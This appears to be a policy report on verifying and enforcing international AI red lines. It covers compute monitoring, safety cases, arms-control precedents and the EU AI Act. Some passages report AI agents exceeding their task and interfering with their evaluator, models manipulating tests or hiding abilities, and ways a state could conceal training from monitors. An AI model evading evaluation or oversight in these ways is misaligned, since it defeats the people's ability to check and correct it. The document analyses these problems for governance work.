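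That willingness disappeared well before their last treaty ended. New START, in force since 2011, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States formally accused Russia of non-compliance in January 2023, and that Russia suspended its participation the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the warhead limits, but each then had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to check the other's compliance. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and neither country now has a legal right to inspect the other's nuclear forces.

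## What could be checked in AI development

A nuclear inspector can weigh plutonium, but an inspector checking an AI red line would find a hall of computers that look the same whether they are answering customers' questions or training a model that can copy itself. Chips used for a forbidden training run would also be no different afterwards from other chips, because computations leave no physical traces, as AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out. By contrast, residue in a factory's pipes can show that it once made sarin.

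Most proposals start with chips because inspectors can count them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China might check each other's compliance. Scher and Thiergart both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which later drafted the superintelligence treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 18 experts. It arranges the verification options in six layers, so that one layer might catch a cheat who got past another. Both reports assume that the cheat may be a determined government.

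| Mechanism | What it can show | How ready it is | What the inspected party gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns AI chips and where they are | Could start within a year, though finding the chips already sold would take longer | The size and location of its computing power |
| Data centre detection | That a large site exists | Works now for very large sites, poorly for small ones | Nothing it could have withheld |
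| Records of training runs | What the operator says each chip did | Companies could start now; convincing a rival state needs more research | Its research priorities and pace |
| Re-running samples | Whether those records are true | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Code, data and model weights, unless the trusted centre keeps them secret |
| On-site access | Whether the declared chips are there and how they connect | Ready now, if governments allow it | The site's layout, and any secret work in the same building |
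| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know | Could start within a year | Whatever the staff decide to tell |

The estimates of readiness come mostly from Scher and Thiergart, who were counting from November 2024.

### Finding the chips

Under a registry, every owner of AI chips would report how many it has, where they are and each sale it makes. Inspectors would visit, check the serial numbers of a random sample and install cameras. They could also watch what goes in and out of the gates, as American and Soviet inspectors did at each other's missile plants from 1988. New chips are fairly easy to follow because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, but companies had already sold millions of chips before anyone proposed a registry.

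Chips could also report their location. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within ten milliseconds cannot be more than about 1,000 km away. This method reveals less than a visit because it only needs to show the chip's general area. It depends on a secret key inside the chip, and a government that extracted the key could use a different machine to answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart thought that chips secure enough to prevent this were at least two years off.

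Undeclared data centres would be hard to find if a government kept each one small. Satellites would probably notice a single site with 50,000 chips or more, but a government that wanted 100,000 H100s for a secret training run could spread them over 20 sites. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide that can draw more than 10 megawatts, and most of the industry's power goes to work other than AI. Even if the slower connections between sites added 30% to the cost, a government could afford it.

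### Finding out what the chips did

No one can tell from a chip's location what it is being used for, so operators would have to keep records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every AI company log each job its chips run, with the chip-hours it took, the user and the model involved. In their example, a company racing ahead uses 66% of its computing to make models more capable, while one that has agreed to slow down uses 20%. Outside auditors would check the companies' figures. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI down needs audits of this kind, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on chips that nobody is monitoring.

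An auditor can test a training log by repeating parts of the training it records. The operator hands over the code, the data and a copy of the model saved at the start of some stretch of training. The auditor reruns that stretch and compares the result with the copy the operator saved at the end. Chips do not always give exactly the same result twice, so the auditor has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest operator may try to hide cheating within them.

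A small sample is enough to find a false entry if many of the entries are false, as with containers of plutonium. If only 0.5% are false, the auditor has to re-run about 460 entries for a 90% chance of finding at least one false one.

This check would put much more secret information at risk. Code and weights are among the most valuable things an AI company owns, and Scher and Thiergart expect that governments may eventually guard them as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. They suggest re-running the samples in a data centre that both sides trust and reporting only whether the log was right. Each government would have to believe that the other had not tampered with the hardware there.

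Auditors also have to check that the recorded uses of the chips add up to nearly all the time available. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, a chip-hour is about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A training run at the upper limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 10²⁴ operations, would need about 280,000 chip-hours, or 3.9% of the month's total. To rule out a hidden run of that size, auditors must account for more than 96% of the chips' time, or more than 99.6% at a site with 100,000 chips.

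Dean and Larsen concede that determined cheating would defeat the basic version of their method, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's computing, the method could easily distinguish 66% from 20%. It would still be too inaccurate to enforce the draft treaty's limit at either of those sites.

One method needs no access to code. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, but a small group of chips can answer questions in text while sending very little data outside the group. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between them. Inspectors would check the cables and leave cameras in place. The pods could still serve customers but would be nearly useless for a large training run. The method mostly uses existing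 equipment and reveals little confidential information, though it might rule out serving images and video. A training technique that needed less communication would make it less effective. Measuring a site's electricity use is even easier but less reliable, because an operator could make training resemble ordinary service by running it 20% slower.

### What employees could report

Insiders exposed the Soviet biological programme and some of Syria's undeclared chemical items. Scher and Thiergart expect insiders to matter for AI as well, and propose protected reporting channels, asylum for people who use them, and interviews on neutral ground. Baker and colleagues also expect insiders to matter. They consider reliance on insiders the simplest of their verification layers to set up, but cannot say how well it would work because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they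 are.

Secret AI projects may come to need fewer people, which would make it less likely that someone reports them. If each person on a project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of 200 people does so is 87%. If AI agents took over most of the work and the project needed only 20 people, the chance would be 18%. The true figure would probably be lower, because a government would also choose those 20 people carefully.

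### Computing power is not capability

Even if all these methods worked perfectly, inspectors would know only that a company had trained a model with, say, 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and which chips, code and data it had used. They would not know whether the model could copy itself to someone else's server or guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Most of the red lines concern what a finished system can do, and compute is only a rough guide to that.

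Baker and colleagues accept that even if inspectors can confirm that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, someone must still show that the rule deals with the danger. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes compute monitoring as governing "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself". A model can also become more capable after training, with no new run to detect, if its operator lets it use more computation on each answer.

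Checks on computing help with tests of capability because they can show which model is being tested. Otherwise a developer could submit a weak model for testing and use a stronger one. The usual solution is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's weights and code. If a secure chip signs the fingerprint during the test and again when the model is in use, an inspector can confirm that the two match without seeing the weights. But developers often adjust their models between outside testing and release, and changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so an inspector cannot tell from the hash whether an adjustment was trivial.

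Once inspectors have the right model, what they can learn depends on the quality of the tests. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) reports that AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them, and that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-funded government. The table groups the facts relevant to two of the red lines by what an inspector would need to check them.

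| | Autonomous replication | Weapons assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable today from outside | Whether the developer has published the weights; whether national law forbids unauthorised copying | Whether the public version refuses a set of test questions; how much it helps novices, if someone pays for a large trial |
| Needs access to the model or the developer's systems | Whether the model can complete a copying task; whether it has tried to copy itself during training or internal use; whether a person approved the copies in the log | What the model can do without its safeguards; whether filters run on every conversation; whether the developer vets the customers who get fuller help |
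| No known test | That the model will never copy itself without permission; that it is not hiding the ability; that no stray copy is running on an undeclared computer | That no user will ever get round the safeguards; that no government is using the model in a secret weapons programme |

Several entries in the middle row are harder to check than they appear. For example, to confirm that filters run on every conversation, inspectors have to know about every running copy of the model. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way to do this is to keep the weights in a few guarded data centres and monitor them closely, which would require much better security against the developer's own staff.

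Attempts to copy or escape would appear first in the developer's internal logs. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face in which AI agents went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has since proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see such logs as they are written. Wagman points out that evaluators inside an American company will not reassure Beijing unless it has some reason to believe them.

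### Making the developer prove it

Every item in the bottom row is a negative claim, which inspectors under weapons treaties rarely have to prove. They look for signs of a breach, and if they find none, the factory stays open without its owner having to prove that it will never make sarin.

The Beijing statement puts the burden of proof on developers. Governments license medicines in the same way, requiring a drug company to show that its product is safe enough before selling it. The rule makes sense for AI too, because the developer has the model, the logs and the money for tests.

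Arms control has one discouraging example of a rule that requires a party to prove a negative. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to account for all its banned weapons. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of them that year and kept poor records. American investigators found after the invasion that Iraq had no stockpiles left by 2003, but it had never been able to prove this to the inspectors. Its earlier lies had made its denials hard to believe. Even so, a party that has complied with such a rule can be condemned for failing to prove it, and an AI developer with a harmless model might face the same problem.

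In practice the proof would take the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Scher and Thiergart list four kinds of argument that a developer might make. For the replication line, they would look roughly like this:

- The model is unable to do it. Testers gave it money, tools and many attempts, and it never started a working copy elsewhere.
- Controls would stop it. The weights sit in a data centre whose outgoing connection is too slow to carry them.
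- The model is trustworthy. It could copy itself but reliably does not.
- Other AI systems, which the developer has already shown to be trustworthy, vouch for it.

The second argument comes closest to proof because it is about hardware. At one megabit a second, copying a terabyte of weights out of the building would take about three months, which would give staff time to notice. An argument from inability is good evidence about the conditions tested, at the time of testing, but it gets weaker as people build better tools for the model to use. The argument from trustworthiness has to cover situations that nobody has tested, including those in which the model has worked out that nobody is watching. Relying on other AI systems raises the same difficulty, because those systems would also have to be shown to be trustworthy.

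The Beijing signatories listed mathematical proof as one option, but it helps only where someone can state exactly what to prove. "This program sends data to these ten addresses and no others" is precise enough, but no one has defined "this model never substantially helps anyone make a weapon" in terms a computer could check. A developer could therefore prove things about the software that confines a model long before it could prove much about the model itself.

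A safety case also covers only the uses it describes. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a system approved for AI research, whose owner would like to use it to run a pharmaceutical company because that is profitable. To confirm that the developer was following its safety case, inspectors would have to re-run parts of the training and check that the promised controls were on.

The reversal also doesn't remove the need for inspectors between states. The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 wanted developers to make their case to domestic authorities. Another government would see only that those authorities had approved the case. A convincing case for one model is no evidence that the same country isn't secretly training another. Inspectors would still have to count chips to rule that out.

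### After the weights are public

Once a developer has published a model's weights, there is no site to inspect. Nobody could watch the destruction of every copy of the weights in the way that inspectors watched the United States destroy its last declared chemical weapons.

Publishing a model's weights also removes most of a safety case. The developer no longer controls the surroundings, so arguments about slow connections and filters do not apply. Users can also retrain the model, so an argument that it is trustworthy holds only until someone changes it. In 2023, researchers stripped the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The developer can then argue only from inability, and would have to show that the model could not cross the line even after hostile users had retrained it and given it better tools. This is a demanding test for weapons assistance, and it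 has to come before publication because no later check can undo the release.

Open weights make testing easier, because any government can download the model and test it thoroughly without asking permission or learning secrets that the developer wanted to keep. A closed model is harder for outsiders to test but easier to withdraw. An agreement that treated the two alike would probably be too lax with open models or too strict with closed ones.

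Theft has much the same effect as publication, except that the thief may keep it secret. A company that publishes nothing may still leak capability through its product, because competitors can distil its model, meaning they train their own models on its answers. Chip inspectors would see distillation only as a fairly small training run. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil.

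### When training gets cheaper

As a given AI capability takes less computing and electricity to develop, compute limits become outdated and cheating becomes easier to hide. Scher and Thiergart use estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed to about a third each year, and that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before.

A secret training run using 100,000 H100s across 20 sites would draw about 120 megawatts in total. If these trends continued for three years, the same capability would need a twenty-seventh of the operations, on chips about four times as efficient. The run would then draw a little over one megawatt, less than a fifth of what each of the 20 sites draws. A monitoring system that began with a few dozen very large data centres would have to extend to thousands of ordinary ones, which would make it more expensive and more intrusive on privacy.

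If governments want to watch whoever has the most capable model in the world, the largest data centres may remain the right place to look, because improvements in training efficiency help their owners too. But the Beijing red lines are fixed levels of ability. If a model that takes 100,000 chips to train can help a novice make a nerve agent, one trained on a few thousand chips will eventually be able to do the same, and the red line on weapons applies to both.

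### Whether checking is good enough

Supporters of an agreement do not claim that verification can be perfect. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they add that states can constrain the development and deployment of advanced AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. There is technical support for their position in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from Oxford University. According to the report, checks on AI in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments installed special hardware and built a data centre that both sides had verified.

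Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that governments prefer to comply. If a government gains G by cheating undetected and loses L when caught, it should expect to lose by cheating once the chance of detection exceeds G ÷ (G + L). That threshold is 25% if the loss is three times the gain, and about 91% if the gain is ten times the loss.

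Her argument therefore depends on how much a lead in AI is worth. Daley similarly argues that warning systems appeal to both sides only if neither expects a brief lead to become permanent. A government that expected a secret training run to give it lasting dominance would accept a high risk of being found out.

Wagman proposes that governments agree on early warning signs and slow down when these appear. A registry and audited logs could reveal some of these signs, such as an unusual rise in chip use. Others, such as AI doing more of the research or models manipulating their tests, are visible only from inside the company.

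In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that none of this can work. They expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. They write that one model can draft a legal brief in the morning and help with protein design in the evening, "with no inspectable change in inventory", and conclude that chip-hours, weights, talent and electricity cannot be inspected. They are right that an inventory cannot show how a model is used, and this is a serious problem for the weapons line. But they go too far with chips and electricity, since inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use. They themselves describe chipmaking equipment as a bottleneck that governments can exploit.

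Daley's objection is harder to answer because he favours monitoring. Records detailed enough to reassure a rival also show how quickly a country can assemble computing power and where its shortages are. So the country restricts access, and the rival becomes more suspicious and asks for more. Better tools for analysing the data make each disclosure more dangerous. He recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not seismologists' calculations. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

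Research on the tools has continued, but they are not ready. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, according to Lifland and colleagues. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, calls for further research and testing before governments settle on practical arrangements. A December survey of the field, *Recent work on AI workload verification* by David (in Somerville) (2026), concludes that a pause agreed today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. Its author is not an expert and wrote it partly with AI, but the conclusion fits the other evidence. The new tools would mainly let data centres do useful work during a pause.

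For the next few years, governments could probably check a promise to declare very large training runs, if they let inspectors in, but they could not check a promise that no system anywhere can replicate itself or help make a weapon. The declarations would have to come early, since Daley warns that a monitoring system which finds a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He suggests that governments start testing the equipment together before they agree on any limit. Seismologists from rival countries did this for two decades before the nuclear test ban treaty, though he doubts there will be as much time for AI.

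## Deciding on a breach and responding to it

Even when a warning comes in time, someone still has to decide whether a state has broken the agreement. This section covers who makes that decision, how many votes it takes, what the other parties can do in response, and whether the accused state can leave the agreement.

| Treaty | Who finds a breach | Votes needed | What can follow | Notice for leaving |
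|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | No named body, though the Security Council may investigate | Nine of 15, with no veto | Whatever the Council decides | Three months |
| CWC | Members, through the Executive Council and the full conference | Two-thirds, if there is no consensus | Loss of rights, recommended collective measures, referral to the UN | 90 days |
| NPT | The IAEA's board, for breaches of inspection agreements | A simple majority | Loss of IAEA help, report to the Security Council | Three months |

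### Russia's complaint to the Security Council

A BWC member that suspects another of a breach can ask for a meeting of all the members or complain to the Security Council. Under Article VI, which NTI reproduces, a complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity". This is a demanding requirement because the treaty has no inspectors to gather evidence.

Russia tried both routes in 2022. It accused the United States and Ukraine of weapons work in American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Both countries denied it, and the UN's disarmament chief had said the UN knew of no such programme. Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022) reports that the treaty's members met in September and could not agree whether the allegations had merit. In October Russia took the matter to the Security Council.

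A Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022). On 2 November 2022, Russia's draft resolution got two votes, its own and China's. France, Britain and the United States voted against it and the other ten members abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint*, so it would have failed even without a veto.

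Arms Control Today points out that no state had asked the Council for such an investigation before, and that the BWC does not explain how one would work. Russia proposed a commission of all 15 Council members, so the accuser and one of the accused would both have been investigators.

Most governments evidently thought the complaint was weak. A strong complaint against a permanent member would probably fail too, because the accused could veto the investigation. The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it, but Council members rarely do, and Russia and the United States both voted in 2022. The UN Secretary-General can investigate without the Council's approval, but only when a biological or chemical weapon has allegedly been used. An AI treaty that copied Article VI would have the same weakness in the cases that matter most, since the United States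 and China lead in AI and both have a veto.

### How Syria lost its vote

The CWC gives its members more ways to act on their own. According to *The Compliance Provisions*, a commentary on the treaty, the CWC doesn't directly state who determines that a breach has occurred, but it leaves the OPCW enough room to decide. Article XII, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets the conference of members suspend a state's rights if that state ignores a request to correct a problem by a deadline.

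At first, a joint body of the UN and the OPCW identified who was behind chemical attacks in Syria, and it blamed Syrian government forces for several. The Trench records that Russia vetoed the renewal of the body's mandate in November 2017, after the body had found Syria responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. In June 2018, CWC members voted to give the OPCW, where no state has a veto, its own team for naming those responsible.

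That team reported in April 2020 on three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin bombs on two days, and that on another day a helicopter had dropped a cylinder of chlorine through the roof of the town's hospital. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court's, and the Syrian government gave the investigators no access.

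In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons, the sites where they had been made and stored, and anything else it still had. Syria did none of this. On 21 April 2021, just over four years after the attacks, the conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office (OPCW, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons*, 2021).

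*States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) reports that the vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, and that the suspension was the first in the organisation's history. The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions, and got 85%. If abstentions had counted, the 87 votes in favour would have been 64% of the total and the motion would have failed. Drafters of an AI treaty would have to decide how to count abstentions, because many governments will prefer not to take sides between powerful states.

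Russia complained that the investigators had exceeded their mandate and that Western governments wanted regime change. Several other states questioned the team's legitimacy. The objection has some legal force, since the convention does not mention such a team, but it does not rebut the evidence about the bombs.

The penalty was mild. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls it largely symbolic, though a political signal. Syria remained a member because the convention does not allow expulsion. Expelling a state would in any case free it from inspection. The conference could also have recommended collective measures, such as sanctions, or formally referred the case to the Security Council. But Russia and China had vetoed sanctions on Syria over chemical weapons in February 2017.

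The suspension did not make Assad's government comply, and it ended only after that government fell. The 2021 decision required Syria to complete every measure before regaining its rights, but OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) let the Executive Council take "any progress made" into account, and stated that this set no precedent. The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) reports that the new authorities had by then amended the old declaration and taken first steps towards destroying what remained. Relaxing the condition was sensible because it rewarded a new government for admitting to its predecessor's weapons.

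### How North Korea left

A state that expects a finding against it can also withdraw. Under Article X of the NPT, a member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other members and the Security Council, but nobody has to accept the explanation.

In early 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites in North Korea, after its samples suggested that the country had made more plutonium than it had declared. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider leaving. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it was due to take effect.

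North Korea revived its old notice of withdrawal on 10 January 2003, a few weeks after expelling the inspectors. It argued that it had to wait only one more day because 89 of the 90 days' notice had already run. Many treaty members reject that argument, but their objection did not delay the weapons programme. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

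In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a survey of exit terms, Finke (2026) finds that no other state has used Article X and that no state has ever left the BWC. So the clause has not led to mass withdrawal from the NPT, and many governments might have refused to join without it. But the one state that used it was in breach of the treaty at the time. A treaty could require a state to resolve any outstanding violations before leaving, though the other members would still need some way to make it stay until then.

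### From states to people and companies

These procedures all concern governments. Treaties apply to a cult, a company or a lone chemist through national law. Article IV of the BWC requires each member to "prohibit and prevent" the banned activities on its territory, and Article VII of the CWC requires each member to enact penalties. CBW Events describes a treaty without such laws as "essentially just a declaration of intent".

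In March 1995, the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, and Japan had no law specifically against making sarin. The Japanese parliament passed one the next month.

A treaty prohibition is simple to redraft as a statute. OPCW quotes a model law that copies the treaty's list of banned acts and puts "No person shall" in front of it. The same edit would work for AI. If states undertook by treaty never to release an AI model that copies itself to other people's computers, a statute could ban anyone from releasing one, with a fine for companies and perhaps prison for executives who do so knowingly.

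However, courts may refuse to apply broad wording to minor cases. American prosecutors once used the statute that implements the CWC against Carol Anne Bond, who had smeared chemicals on a rival's door handle and letterbox, causing a minor burn on the rival's thumb. In 2014 the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover an ordinary local assault. A judge might similarly refuse to apply a law on self-replicating AI to a student whose program copied itself around a university network.

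Getting every country to legislate takes decades. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) gives the position 28 years after the CWC took effect:

| National law, July 2025 | States | Share of 193 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers all the basic measures | 130 | 67% |
| Covers some of them | 36 | 19% |
| None, or none reported | 27 | 14% |

The basic measures include penalties, controls on trade in chemicals and jurisdiction over crimes abroad. States report on their own laws, and only nine of the 27 states with no reported laws answered the latest request for information, so the actual laws could be better or worse than the reports suggest. Small gaps are tolerable for nerve agents because a programme needs equipment and suppliers. Gaps would matter more for AI because a developer could rent computers in a country without a law and serve customers elsewhere.

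### Market access as a penalty

The Beijing signatories proposed to address this with an audit of each country's rules, which would decide the country's access to global markets. If a country let its companies ignore the red lines, those companies would be unable to sell abroad.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has something similar. From 1990 its members could not import the main controlled chemicals from countries outside the agreement, and from 1993 they could not export to those countries. They also stopped importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out could still trade if members found that it followed the same limits, which is close to the Beijing idea. Every UN member eventually joined. The trade measures probably helped, although poorer countries also received money to make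 the change, and industry found affordable substitutes.

AI lacks several of the conditions that made this work. The protocol could not take effect until countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so countries outside it stood to lose most of their customers as soon as it did. If the United States or China stayed out of an AI agreement, its members would have to refuse some of the world's best models, which would hurt their own businesses. The threat is more credible against a country that needs American or Chinese customers, chips or cloud services.

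Customs officers can stop a refrigerator at the border, but someone abroad can use a model over an ordinary internet connection or download its weights in an afternoon. Governments could still block payments and business contracts. This would hurt a company that depends on subscriptions, but not one that gives its model away or a state laboratory that has nothing to sell. The state laboratory is the more worrying case for the red line on weapons.

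The audit would also examine a country's laws, and good laws do not guarantee that a company is safe. A careful developer would lose its market if its country regulated AI badly, while a careless developer in a country with strict rules would keep selling until the regulator caught it. The signatories did not say who would appoint the auditors or whether a country could appeal.

### Three levels of enforcement

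The question-and-answer section of *Global Call for AI Red Lines* divides enforcement among three levels. A treaty would harmonise the rules so that companies could not move to a more lenient country. National governments would license advanced systems, order safety audits and "impose severe penalties". An international technical body, modelled on the IAEA, would develop auditing methods and independently check compliance.

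This is a sensible division of labour for companies, and it resembles how the CWC reaches chemical plants. But because all the penalties are national, it does not settle what happens when the offender is a government, or when a government will not punish a company it depends on. The technical body could report what it found, but the IAEA itself can do little more than cut off its own help and refer a case to the Security Council, where it would again be subject to the veto. States still need a rule for deciding cases against other states, like the two-thirds vote that suspended Syria.

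### When companies move their own lines

The organisers also argue that companies have begun to apply red lines through their safety frameworks. They quote OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of a model with critical cyberattack abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company can enforce such a line on itself faster than any treaty body could, but it can also change the line, as several companies have done.

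- **OpenAI, January 2024.** The company removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, while keeping a ban on using its products to develop weapons.
- **Google, February 2025.** It dropped a list of applications that it had promised since 2018 not to pursue, which included weapons and surveillance that breaks international norms.
- **OpenAI, April 2025.** Its revised framework no longer treated persuasion as a category with its own risk threshold. It also allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said that it would announce any such change and first check that overall risk would not rise meaningfully.
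- **Anthropic, May 2025.** About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet, so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders trying to steal the weights.
- **Anthropic, February 2026.** It gave up its 2023 promise to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It argued that stopping alone would leave less careful developers to set the pace.

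Anthropic's argument for the last change is reasonable, and it is also an argument against relying on voluntary red lines. If a promise is only worth keeping when competitors keep it too, the company needs an agreement that binds those competitors. OpenAI's clause about competitors follows the same logic, because it means one developer can treat another's lapse as permission for its own.

Some revisions add commitments, as when Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The Global Call's organisers mention that in early 2026 Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the US Department of War and refused to drop its limits on using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for running weapons without human control. The department responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which penalised the company for keeping its limits.

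If a rival crosses a red line, an AI developer can drop that line from its own policy with only its board's approval. A chemical company cannot remove sarin from Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention if a rival starts making it. California's law now requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, so outsiders can see the change, but they have no right to stop it.

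### The European Union's banned practices

The best working example of an AI prohibition with penalties is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. It has applied since February 2025, and the fines since that August. The original list has eight practices:

- manipulating people in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm
- exploiting people who are vulnerable through age, disability or poverty
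- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting crimes from a person's profile alone
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping
- inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing children

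EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to add systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who have not consented.

Article 5 covers most of what the red lines statements leave open. It binds companies that sell an AI system, including foreign companies that sell into the EU, and organisations that use one. National market surveillance authorities enforce it, and offenders can appeal to a court. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €1.4 billion.

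There is no well-known fine under Article 5 so far. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), national authorities were still comparing their experience with the bans at a meeting in Brussels on 18 November 2026. An older case suggests they may have trouble collecting fines from companies with no assets or customers within reach. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from photographs it had scraped from the internet, a practice Article 5 now bans. Regulators in several European countries fined it under data protection law, including €30.5 million in the Netherlands in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and that the law did not apply to it.

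Most of the gravest red lines are missing from the list.

| Red line | Position under the AI Act | Maximum fine for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Banned, within limits | €35 million or 7% |
| Mass surveillance | Some methods banned | €35 million or 7% |
| AI passing as human | Users must be told, unless it is obvious | €15 million or 3% |
| Replication, weapons assistance, cyberattacks | Developers of the most capable general models must assess and reduce the risk | €15 million or 3% |
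| Nuclear launch decisions, autonomous weapons | Outside the law, which excludes military uses | None |

European legislators banned uses they could describe and left dangerous capabilities to supervision. A developer has a duty to manage the dangers of replication and weapons assistance, but no result is forbidden outright. The fine for breaching that duty is less than half the fine for reading employees' emotions. The rules differ because an inspector can establish that an office uses emotion recognition software, but nobody can yet prove that a model will never help someone commit a poisoning.

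The European Commission supervises those general models and has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. It can also order a company to restrict a model or take it off the market. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

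Campaigners want the EU to go further. The Future Society and the French Center for AI Safety, both organisers of the Global Call, joined others in an open letter urging EU leaders to use every step available, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check those declarations. The second request is more important, because a high fine deters little if the regulator learns of a breach only from the company that committed it.

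### Leaving an agreement to limit AI

An AI treaty would need its own exit terms, and few people have thought about them. In a paper for a July 2026 workshop in Seoul, Finke considers an agreement between China and the NATO countries to cap the computing used in training. Such a cap is meant to gain time, so the parties need to know when they may raise it. None of the surveyed treaties has a test for declaring its purpose achieved, and they mostly deal with a member that wants to leave early.

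The paper compares several possible tests. A fixed end date is easy to verify but has little to do with whether AI has become safe, and developers could spend the last year preparing to race. A period without AI accidents is easy to manipulate, because someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause an accident. Progress in safety research would be the most accurate test, but scientists do not agree on what would be enough.

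Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

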